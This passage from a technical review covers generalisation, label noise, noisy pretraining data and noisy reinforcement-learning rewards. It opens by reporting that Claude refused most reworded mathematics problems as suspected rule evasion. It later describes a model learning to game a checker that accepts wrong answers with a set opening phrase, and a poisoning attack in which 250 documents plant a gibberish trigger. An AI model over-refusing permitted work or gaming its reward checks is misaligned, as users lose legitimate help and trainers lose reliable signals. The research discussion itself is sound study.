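Claude's result reflects its refusals more than its mathematical ability. It refused most problems with rearranged symbols, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it treat them as attempts to get around its rules. A refusal still fails the user, but it is easier to notice than a wrong answer.

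Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average and up to 100% under individual rules. The loss depended heavily on the layout. When the text ran left and right along the rows of a grid, Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3 solved 16%. When it ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. Rules that scatter the letters also break up the tokens that language models normally process.

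Part of the loss may come from a limit on answer length. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, and Nemotron averaged 27,000 on one rule without solving any problems. A second experiment replaced the puzzles with several ordinary problems that models had to solve in one reply, and only the last one counted. All five open-weight models, with 7 billion to 120 billion weights, did worse on the last problem when others came before it, which suggests that their own earlier reasoning distracted them. The leading commercial models were less affected.

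These results weaken the case for applying Zhao and colleagues' conclusions to the strongest models. GPT-5.4 could follow an unusual rule described in plain words and then solve a hard problem, a combination of skills that is probably uncommon in training data. But the benchmark does not show whether the mathematics was also new to the model. The competition problems were public, so a model that had seen one could decode the text and remember the answer. *GSM-Symbolic* made recalling answers harder by changing the numbers.

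### Proofs of open problems

If a language model proves a result that nobody had proved before, it cannot have copied the proof from its training data, so the proof is stronger evidence of generalisation than a correct answer to a reworded competition problem. The evidence is stronger still if the result contradicts what most experts expected, because a model that only repeated the prevailing view would get it wrong.

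If a model finds such a proof, the critics' strongest claim, that language models can only reproduce reasoning they have already seen, is wrong. A weaker claim could still be right, because a long proof can be new even if each step resembles something familiar, and we can't tell from its correctness how close the steps were to the training data. But even then, the model would have combined familiar steps in new ways, which Zhao and colleagues' models could not do and which is how people produce much of their mathematics.

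A new proof is weak evidence of how often a model is right. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and a reliable checker rejects all the wrong ones. After 5,000 independent attempts, the probability of at least one correct proof is $1-0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3%. Without the checker, a user who asked once would get a wrong proof 99.9% of the time. A real model's success rate may be far higher, but a verified proof is equally convincing whatever the rate.

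Most uses of deep networks have no such checker. A doctor using a model to diagnose a patient at a new hospital cannot run it 5,000 times and keep the correct answer. The doctor needs to know the model's error rate on similar patients, which cannot be estimated from a proof of an open mathematics problem.

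## Wrong labels in training data

Few large training sets have entirely correct labels. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) note in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that people often hire non-experts to label images, or label a picture with the search word used to find it. Both methods produce some wrong labels. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong, but even more on whether the errors follow a pattern.

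### Why random errors can cancel out

Suppose a task has ten classes, and 60% of the labels in each class are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine. Among photographs of cats, 40% still have the label "cat", while each of the other labels appears on less than 7%. A learner that picks the most common label for each kind of image will therefore still be right.

With $K$ classes, the right label stays the most common one as long as the fraction of wrong labels is below $(K-1)/K$, or 90% for ten classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this threshold some kinds of network reach the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows, without any special treatment of the noise.

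Experiments have come close to the threshold. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every clean one and still achieved test accuracy above 90%. If the random labels are spread evenly, the correct digit has 11 of every 101 labels and each other digit has 10.

Learning from noisy labels takes more data. In the cat example, the right label leads any particular rival by two standard deviations after about 13 labels for similar images. If the right label leads by 11 to 10, this takes about 8,500 labels. The learner must also be flexible enough to find the most common label for every input. Patrini and colleagues cite work in which even mild, uniform noise made simple linear models perform little better than guessing.

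In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) went past the threshold by giving every MNIST training image a wrong label. Their networks' test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. The networks had evidently learned to recognise each digit and predict a different one, because no training image had its correct label.

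### Errors that follow a pattern

If every mislabelled cat is labelled "dog", correct labels no longer outnumber wrong ones once half the cats are mislabelled. Patrini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by relabelling 60% of the images in five of the ten classes: trucks as cars, birds as aeroplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs, and dogs as cats. Only 30% of all labels were wrong, but a learner that predicts the most common label for each class would misclassify all five classes and score 50%. A 32-layer network scored 53.6%, compared with 90.1% without the added noise.

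Patterned errors can also do more harm than random ones when the right label is still the most common. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a text classifier that sorts questions into 12 topics. The classifier lost about 2.0 percentage points of accuracy for every 10% of labels changed at random, but 3.7 points when the wrong label was always the topic that clean models most often confused with the right one, such as "password" for "login". These figures come from single runs.

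Label errors that depend on the input can be even worse. Suppose 97% of the labels in a set of chest X-rays are right, but every faint case of pneumonia is labeled "healthy". A network that learns these labels perfectly will miss every faint case. More data from the same source would not help, because the faint cases in it would be mislabeled too.

### Shared patterns first, wrong labels later

The networks of Zhang and colleagues eventually fitted every wrong label, but networks usually learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found this by comparing training on real data with training on noise. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) tracked a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. Early in training, the network predicted the true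 class for many wrongly labelled images, but later it predicted their wrong labels instead.

A simple linear model shows how this can happen. It is trained on 1,000 examples from two classes, 200 of them mislabeled. Each input combines a signal shared by its whole class with noise of its own. All the examples push on the weight for the signal, 800 in the right direction and 200 in the wrong one, for a net push of 600. Each example is the only one that pushes on the weights for its own noise, but that noise may be much larger than the signal, so we assume this push is 300.

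After the first small step, the signal and the noise both favour the given label on a correctly labelled example. On a wrongly labelled one, the signal favours the true class by 600 and the noise favours the given label by 300, so the model outputs the true class. As training continues, the correctly labelled examples contribute less to each update because their loss is now low, while the wrongly labelled ones still contribute a lot. The signal weight almost stops growing, but the memorised noise keeps growing until it outweighs the signal, and the model then outputs the wrong labels.

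*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer convolutional network goes through both stages on data of this kind. At the end of the first stage, the network classifies every training example by its true class. By the time the training loss is close to zero, it has fitted a fixed share of the wrong labels, and its test error is at least half the lower of the two classes' flipping rates. With rates of 20% and 30%, the error is at least 10%. This bound applies to test inputs that contain noise from the training inputs. If the test noise is new, memorising the training noise may do little harm, as in benign overfitting.

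Early stopping uses this order by ending training before the network memorises many wrong labels. The difficulty is to know when to stop, but held-out examples can help even if their labels are noisy too. In the example with 60% noise, a network with a true accuracy of $A$ matches a fraction

$$0.4A+\frac{0.6}{9}(1-A)$$

of the held-out labels on average. This rises and falls with $A$, so the best moment to stop is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones, apart from sampling error. The argument does not work if the errors follow a pattern that the network can learn.

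Baygorrea and Gomes tried a rule for stopping training that needs no held-out data. Training stops when a measure of the network's predictions, which is highest at moderate confidence, peaks. With evenly spread label noise of up to 40%, the rule worked about as well as established ones, but at 60% and above it did much worse. When every wrong label was the next digit up, the peak came within the first two passes through the data.

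### A rule hidden behind memorised answers

A network that has memorised wrong labels may still contain the right rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used half of the 12,769 possible problems for training and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. Each problem appears only once, so a network has to find the right answer by combining evidence from many different problems rather than by counting the labels for that one.

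Large networks fitted all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and with heavy noise they often gave wrong answers to new problems as well. Liu and Lu then examined the weights. In networks trained on correct answers, the weights of each hidden unit form a wave as the input number $i$ goes from 0 to 112, roughly

$$u_i=\lambda\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega i}{113}+\varphi\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the height of the wave, $\omega$ is the number of complete cycles and $\varphi$ is the starting point. Waves suit the task because they repeat after 113 steps, as the remainders do.

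Liu and Lu filtered trained networks by keeping only the strongest wave in each unit. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered networks solved nearly all the test problems. The removed parts, used alone, could still reproduce many of the wrong answers but solved few new problems. So the networks had learned the rule, but the memorised answers were overriding it. A similar filter on a transformer raised its test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%, while the share of wrong training answers it reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%.

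The filter works because Liu and Lu knew what the right solution looks like. Choosing whole units to keep without that knowledge helped much less. The experiment shows that a rule can survive heavy noise, but it doesn't provide a general way to recover the rule, because nobody knows the equivalent of these waves for recognising pneumonia.

They also report an exception to the usual order of learning. When each step used the whole training set, the networks fitted wrong arithmetic answers slightly faster than right ones at the very start. Chance explains a similar result from Liu and Lu on MNIST with 5% noise, where a network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones after one pass. A network that is wrong on 97.1% of images will match a randomly chosen wrong label 10.8% of the time (97.1%/9) without memorising anything. After the second pass, Liu and Lu's network matched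 46.3% of the right labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones. The arithmetic result is better evidence, because a random guess would match a given arithmetic answer less than 1% of the time.

### Correcting the loss

If engineers know how often each class gets each wrong label, they can allow for this in training. The transition matrix $T$ holds these rates, with $T_{ij}$ the probability that an example of class $i$ receives the label $j$. For the earlier example of a program that misses 20% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of other scans, with pneumonia first and healthy second,

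$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.20\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

If a scan has a probability $p$ of showing pneumonia, its recorded label is "pneumonia" with probability $0.05+0.75p$. At $p=0.55$ that probability is 46%, so a network that learns the recorded labels perfectly will call the scan healthy even though pneumonia is more likely.

Patrini and colleagues' forward correction converts the network's probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the recorded labels before computing the loss:

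$$\ell_{\text{forward}}=-\ln\sum_i T_{i\tilde y}\;p(i\mid x),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the recorded label. Suppose the network gives a scan a 90% probability of pneumonia. It then expects the label "pneumonia" with probability $0.9\times0.80+0.1\times0.05=0.725$. If the recorded label is "healthy", the loss is $-\ln0.275\approx1.29$ instead of the usual $-\ln0.1\approx2.30$. The network therefore pays less for disagreeing with a label that is quite likely to be wrong.

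Their backward correction multiplies the vector of ordinary losses by the inverse of $T$. For the same scan, the loss becomes −0.48 if the label is "pneumonia" and 2.45 if it is "healthy". A scan that really shows pneumonia is labeled "pneumonia" 80% of the time and "healthy" 20% of the time, so its average loss is $0.8\times(-0.48)+0.2\times2.45\approx0.105$, the same as with a correct label.

With unlimited data and the correct $T$, both corrections lead to the same best network as clean labels would. The proof requires $T$ to have an inverse and errors to depend only on the true class. In practice, $T$ also has to be estimated. Patrini and colleagues do this by training a network on the noisy labels and finding the example it assigns to each class most confidently. If that example is a perfect case of pneumonia and the network gives it an 80% probability of the label "pneumonia", the first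 row of $T$ is 0.80 and 0.20. But a network that has memorised its labels gives each of them a probability close to 100%, so the estimated $T$ would make the labels look clean.

The table shows test accuracy for forward correction. For CIFAR-100, 60% of the labels in each class changed to those of one similar class.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, simulated errors | CIFAR-100, simulated errors | Clothing1M, real errors |
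|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.6% | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Corrected, true matrix | 87.6% | 68.4% | not known |
| Corrected, estimated matrix | 77.6% | 15.9% | 69.8% |

Clothing1M contains a million images of clothing with real labelling errors. The correction used a matrix of error rates estimated from 50,000 images that had both an original label and a checked one, so the estimate should have been good. The correction still raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, probably because real errors depend on the image as well as its class. Training on the 50,000 checked labels alone gave 75.2%. Training on the million original labels with the correction, and then on the checked ones, gave the best result, 80.4%. Patrini and colleagues did not run the same two steps without the correction, so it is unknown how much the correction contributed to that gain.

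### Selecting and relabelling suspect examples

Another remedy is to find the wrong labels and remove or replace them. Early in training, a network that has learned the shared pattern still predicts a different label for most mislabeled examples, so those examples have a high loss. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that, in its simplified setting, the loss separates right labels from wrong ones at the end of the first stage of training.

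Selection by loss assumes that wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones. This can fail if the errors follow the content of the image, because the network may learn them early and they will then have a low loss. A correct label on a rare kind of image can also have a high loss, so removing that example loses useful information. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) discouraged networks from memorising individual training examples. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorising helps when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds of image.

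*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) tested selection on labelling errors caused by damage to the images. Co-Teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other, did poorly at high noise rates, while ordinary training remained fairly stable. Methods that did well on older benchmarks of input-dependent noise did not necessarily do well on this one.

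Relabelling keeps the image and changes the label. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a cautious version in which the network trains on a weighted mixture of the given label and its own prediction. This assumes the prediction is right more often than the given label, and if the network is confidently wrong, training will reinforce its mistakes.

Engineers may also want to check the labels after training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that after forty passes through the data, wrong labels had much the same losses as right ones, so the losses no longer helped to find them. Its method instead flags an example if a proposed label scores higher than the given one. Across 19 noisy settings with known true classes, the proposed label was correct for 39% to 93% of the mislabeled examples, with a median of 73%.

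If 20% of labels are wrong and the method flags exactly those, relabelling at the median rate would still leave 5.4% of all labels wrong. The evidence is weaker for real errors. This comparison excludes Food-101N, a collection of food photographs labelled from the web, because nobody knows the true classes of its mislabelled images. A person who checks the flagged examples could catch many of the remaining mistakes, though this takes time.

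### Accuracy on the wrong line

Wrong labels can also reverse the usual positive relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues found that this can happen when networks fit noisy labels exactly and the inputs contain nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task.

They first used a version of Colored MNIST. Colour agreed with the label on 35% of images in one training source and 70% in the other, but on only 10% in the test set, whose labels were all correct. They trained networks of different widths until each had fitted every training label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy had higher OOD accuracy when there was little label noise, but lower OOD accuracy when there was more.

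The other experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site, such as military facilities. In 90% of the training images, the kind of site was paired with a particular region of the world. Sanyal and colleagues made half the training labels noisy, trained about 400 networks and tested them on images from a later period.

| Training labels | Training set fitted exactly? | Relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy |
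|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The networks in the last row, the control, had not memorised all the wrong labels because they had stopped early, had stronger regularisation or were narrower. Noise alone was therefore not enough to reverse the relationship. Networks that fitted noisy labels showed almost no correlation between the two accuracies when region and site were not linked.

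Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a theorem about linear classifiers. The signal features determine the label, and the shift changes only the nuisance features. Suppose the classifier uses $k$ nuisance features. The theorem has three conditions:

- The weight on each of these features has a size between $\tau$ and $M$, so none of them is negligible.
- On average, the shift moves these features against the classifier's weights, by at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight.
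- The scores are small. No input that the classifier puts in the positive class scores more than $k\tau\gamma$.

If $C$ is the highest of those scores and $\sigma$ measures the random variation in the shift, the shift reverses the classifier's answer on any such input with a probability of at least

$$1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\Big).$$

For example, suppose every nuisance weight has size 0.1, with $\gamma=0.25$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $C=1$. The probability is then at least 22% with 50 nuisance features and at least 98.9% with 100.

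Wrong labels lead to such weights because the classifier cannot fit them with the signal features and has to use nuisance features instead. More data can therefore lower OOD accuracy, since at a fixed noise rate a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. Both accuracies rose when the labels were clean.

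However, Sanyal and colleagues designed the shift in this simulation after training, to move each nuisance feature against that classifier's own weight. A real shift would not depend on the weights. When they varied the angle between the shift and the worst possible direction, the relationship was negative within 45 degrees and turned positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. In 299 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is nearly always 80 to 100 degrees from the worst one. The image experiments avoid this problem because their shifts were fixed beforehand, but they combine artificial label noise with strong spurious correlations, and the claim that more data makes things worse rests on the simulation.

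Later studies that test the reversal directly on naturally occurring errors are hard to find. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), for example, cites the result as background. The closest independent evidence is slightly older. In *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), Qiao and Low also found that label noise makes networks rely more on spurious features, but in their setting more data helped.

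They compare how many examples each rule leaves the network to memorise. Suppose colour matches the true label on 90% of 1,000 images and shape always does. With clean labels, a network that uses shape has nothing to memorise, while one that uses colour must memorise 100 exceptions. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, shape leaves 250 examples to memorise and colour leaves 300, so the advantage of shape falls from 100 examples to 50. If colour is easier to learn, this smaller advantage may no longer be enough to make shape the better choice. With 10,000 images and the same share of wrong labels, the advantage grows to 500.

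The two results differ because the papers study different shifts. In Qiao and Low's test data, the spurious correlation no longer holds but the nuisance features are unchanged, so what the network has memorised about those features does little harm. Sanyal and colleagues' simulation shifts the nuisance features. Whether a larger noisy dataset helps therefore depends on what will change later, which engineers often do not know when they collect the data.

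Qiao and Low also measured the effect of noise on real photographs. With 10% of the training labels wrong, the accuracy of standard training on the worst group fell from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA, and from 86.7% to 61.4% on a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species. IRM had resisted memorising wrong labels and outperformed standard training on Colored MNIST, but it did slightly worse than standard training on these two photograph datasets, at 59.3% and 58.8%.

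## Noisy text and noisy rewards in language-model training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token in a text, so the text provides both the inputs and the labels. A garbled web page therefore brings both input noise and label noise. After pretraining, engineers usually fine-tune the model on examples of particular tasks. Many then use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where noise comes from both the data and the checks.

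### Random tokens in pretraining text

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 8 billion tokens of web text with random tokens added. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% when random tokens made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when they made up 20%.

A short calculation shows why the harm can be so small. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the documents are random, and $P(x)$ is the true probability of an ordinary document $x$. An ideal model of the mixture gives $x$ a probability of at least $(1-\alpha)P(x)$, so the noise adds at most

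$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

to the model's total loss on the document. For $\alpha=0.2$ that is 0.22 nats, or about 0.0002 nats per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. Nearly all of it falls on the first few tokens, before the model can tell which kind of document it is reading. Real models do somewhat worse because they have limited capacity and because, in a fixed number of training steps, noise takes the place of useful text.

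In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at higher noise levels and on downstream tasks. They trained a model with 160 million weights for 10,000 steps and replaced some of the training sequences with random tokens. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. Perplexity on this task is the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. In PIQA, the model chooses between two completions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

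| Sequences replaced | Loss on clean text | LAMBADA perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 405 | 60.5% |
| 10% | 3.659 | 405 | 59.9% |
| 30% | 3.719 | 489 | 59.6% |
| 50% | 3.818 | 797 | 58.5% |

With 50% noise, the loss rose by 5%, but perplexity on LAMBADA nearly doubled. Most of the rise in loss came from training on less ordinary text. Guo, Peng and colleagues doubled the number of steps at 50% noise, so the model trained on as much ordinary text as the clean model had. Its loss was then 3.656, only 0.029 above the clean model's.

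Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, provide more evidence for this explanation. For a model of fixed size, they fitted the loss with

$$L=E+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $Q$ is the share of training samples left intact. In each corrupted sample, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. The fit gave $\beta\approx0.396$ and $\gamma\approx0.401$. The loss therefore depends on $D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}$, with $\gamma/\beta\approx1.01$, so corrupting half the samples does about as much harm as throwing them away.

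A model is more robust than this when $\gamma$ is below $\beta$. Subramanyam and colleagues instead describe their models as more robust because $\gamma$ is below 1. Their description does fit a second experiment, on translation, where $\gamma/\beta$ was 0.69 and a data set with half its samples corrupted was as useful as a clean one about 62% of its size.

Guo, Peng and colleagues also tried to make models more resistant to noise. Before pretraining, they briefly trained each model on sequences from 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights, which produce text that looks like noise but has some structure. In a model with a billion weights and 15% noise, this lowered the perplexity on LAMBADA from 160 to 94. Without any noise, perplexity also fell, from 114 to 77, so much of the benefit doesn't come from resistance to noise.

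### When noise stops training altogether

Ru and colleagues saw no failed training runs, but they mostly drew their noise from the whole vocabulary. Real noise often uses few tokens, as in hash codes, which consist of digits and a few letters. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens from a set of only five into ordinary documents. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps.

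Each experiment used 20 random seeds. For models with 540 million weights, no run diverged at 30% noise and every run diverged at 70%. Deeper models were more likely to diverge. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15% of runs at 5% noise, although no model diverged on clean text. The choice of the five noise tokens made little difference, but fewer runs diverged when the set of noise tokens was larger.

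The failed runs had very large attention scores, which determine how strongly each earlier token affects a prediction. Normalising the vectors used to calculate these scores prevented every failure, even at 70% noise. Cleaning the data was still better because, among runs that did not diverge, those trained on noisier data had a higher loss on clean text.

Low loss does not guarantee good results on later tasks either. Ru and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to their models' features for four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% with clean pretraining and 71.3% with 20% uniform noise. It fell to 69.8% with 5% noise concentrated in a narrow band of the vocabulary, even though this noise raised the loss less than the same amount of uniform noise. The drop nearly disappeared with a small neural network as the classifier, so it may reflect how the features were arranged more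 than what information they contained.

### Low-quality text and filters

Web text contains far more advertising, boilerplate and broken formatting than pure random tokens, and developers usually filter most of it out. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this filtering is necessary. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. They trained models of different sizes, often with many passes through the same text, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections.

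The smallest model, with 15 million weights, did better with most filters than with none. From 330 million weights upwards, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which could have made the comparison unfair, but the unfiltered sample still did better when Mohri and colleagues increased the filtered set to 100 million tokens.

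They also deliberately added junk, either made-up words or extra web pages with their words in random order. Small models did worse with either kind. The model with 330 million weights eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when there were several times as many shuffled pages as ordinary ones. With eight times as many, it had not caught up with the model trained without them when training ended. A shuffled page still contains information, since "France" and "Paris" tend to appear on the same page whatever the order of the words. The advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, where there are no earlier words to show whether the page is shuffled, as the calculation for random documents would suggest. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks showed roughly the same trends but varied more.

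Developers still have reason to filter at current compute budgets, because filtering keeps the model from spending training steps on text that teaches it little. Unfiltered text gives better results only with enough compute, and the amount needed grows quickly with the size of the collection. For the 240 trillion tokens in one version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs.

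*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines filters that keep the pages most similar to a small high-quality collection. These filters improved scores on downstream tasks without necessarily improving the model's predictions of the high-quality text.

A language model cannot set aside fluent pages with wrong facts as another kind of document. Mohri and colleagues give a simple theoretical model in which the prediction depends on the share of similar training statements that are right. If that share is 90%, a filter that keeps 2% of the right statements and 1% of the wrong ones raises it to 94.7%, while one that keeps 1% of the right and 2% of the wrong lowers it to 81.8%. A filter for style might have either effect. Mohri and colleagues also searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to questions in four subjects and found at least ten times as many that supported the right answer as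 contradicted it, but the check was small and used a language model as the judge.

Deliberately planted text can do harm in far smaller amounts than random noise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, so the average effect of random noise can't be used to predict what an attacker can achieve.

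### Three kinds of noise in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses much less data, and each example has a specific right answer. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of wrong answers, typing errors and grammatical errors on three tasks. The tasks are judging whether a review is positive, scored by accuracy; answering questions about a passage, scored by overlap with the right answer (F1); and translating English to French, scored by overlap with a reference translation (BLEU). The typing errors affected about 10% of the words in an altered input, and the grammatical errors about 15%.

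| Task | Model | Clean data | 20% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | 40% typing errors | 40% grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
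| Questions | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers did by far the most damage. Reversing 40% of the review labels reduced Qwen2's performance almost to the level of guessing.

The paper suggests that typing and grammatical errors sometimes help by discouraging overfitting. The evidence is weak because some scores vary for no clear reason. Llama-2's score on questions, for example, was 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but 73.9 with 40%. The comparison between text errors and wrong answers is also uneven, since a wrong answer replaces everything the model should learn from an example, while a few misspelled words leave most of the input readable.

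The paper compares each model trained with noise to its cleanly trained counterpart, layer by layer, to find where the noise had its effect. It measures how much the features changed and how well the right answer could be read from them. The features changed most in the layers that carried the most information about the task. The attention weights changed less, and the ranking of tokens by attention stayed nearly the same. This suggests that the models still processed the text in much the same way but connected it to the wrong answers.

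### What a faulty checker does to the gradient

In reinforcement learning, a checker can make mistakes even when every reference answer is right. Suppose it accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a right one with probability $b$, whatever the answer looks like. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$(1-b)\,p+a\,(1-p)=a+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

The constant $a$ does not depend on the model's weights, so the gradient is

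$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]=(1-a-b)\,\nabla p.$$

As long as $a+b$ is below 1, the gradient points in the same direction as with a perfect checker. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, it is 30% smaller. Improving the model's success rate from 40% to 50% then raises the expected reward from 0.38 to 0.45, a gain of 0.07 instead of 0.10. A higher learning rate can restore the step size, but it also amplifies the steps' random variation, so training needs more samples.

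Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same relationship and use it to correct the rewards, much as Patrini and colleagues corrected the loss for noisy labels. One correction replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\frac{r-a}{1-a-b},$$

which in the example is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. On average, right answers then earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0.

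Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, can cancel this correction. It samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so shifting and rescaling all the rewards has no effect. Cai and colleagues therefore put their corrected values directly into the update instead. Their other correction needs only $b$, which they estimate by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker. Both corrections improved mathematical reasoning under simulated and real checker errors, and the second was more stable under heavy noise.

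### When the model can find the checker's mistakes

The derivation fails if some wrong answers are more likely to be accepted than others. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that the checker accepts the wrong answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the model gives it. The expected reward becomes

$$(1-b)\,p+\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}a(y)\,\pi(y),$$

and the model can now increase it without answering more questions correctly.

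Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models used as checkers accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of wrong answers with a certain opening. At first, 40% of the model's answers are right and 1% are wrong answers with that opening. The checker accepts about 11% of all wrong answers, so its error rates look much like those in the harmless case. But a model that is always right would get an average reward of 0.80, while one that always uses the opening and is always wrong would get 0.90. Training that fully maximised this reward would reduce the success rate to zero. The false-positive rate measured at the start would also no longer apply, because training changes which answers the checker receives.

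Wrongly rejected answers are usually less dangerous than wrongly accepted ones. In one mathematics data set that Cai and colleagues discuss, more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were right. If such a checker rejects right answers because of their format, the model may simply learn the format the checker accepts.

### Spurious rewards

The formula for a checker with constant error rates also predicts the effect of random and reversed rewards. If the checker accepts half of all answers at random, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, so $1-a-b$ is zero and the average gradient vanishes. If it accepts every wrong answer and rejects every correct one, both are 1, so $1-a-b$ is $-1$ and the average gradient reverses.

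*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported substantial gains on mathematics tests after training Qwen2.5-Math models with random or incorrect rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Random rewards again raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy or reduced it.

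They suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. To check this, they gave base models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

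Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on the newer LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that it had memorised many of the older problems. The usual chat format also lowered the untrained model's score, and much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to that format.

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly damaged its performance. All three results match the formula's predictions.

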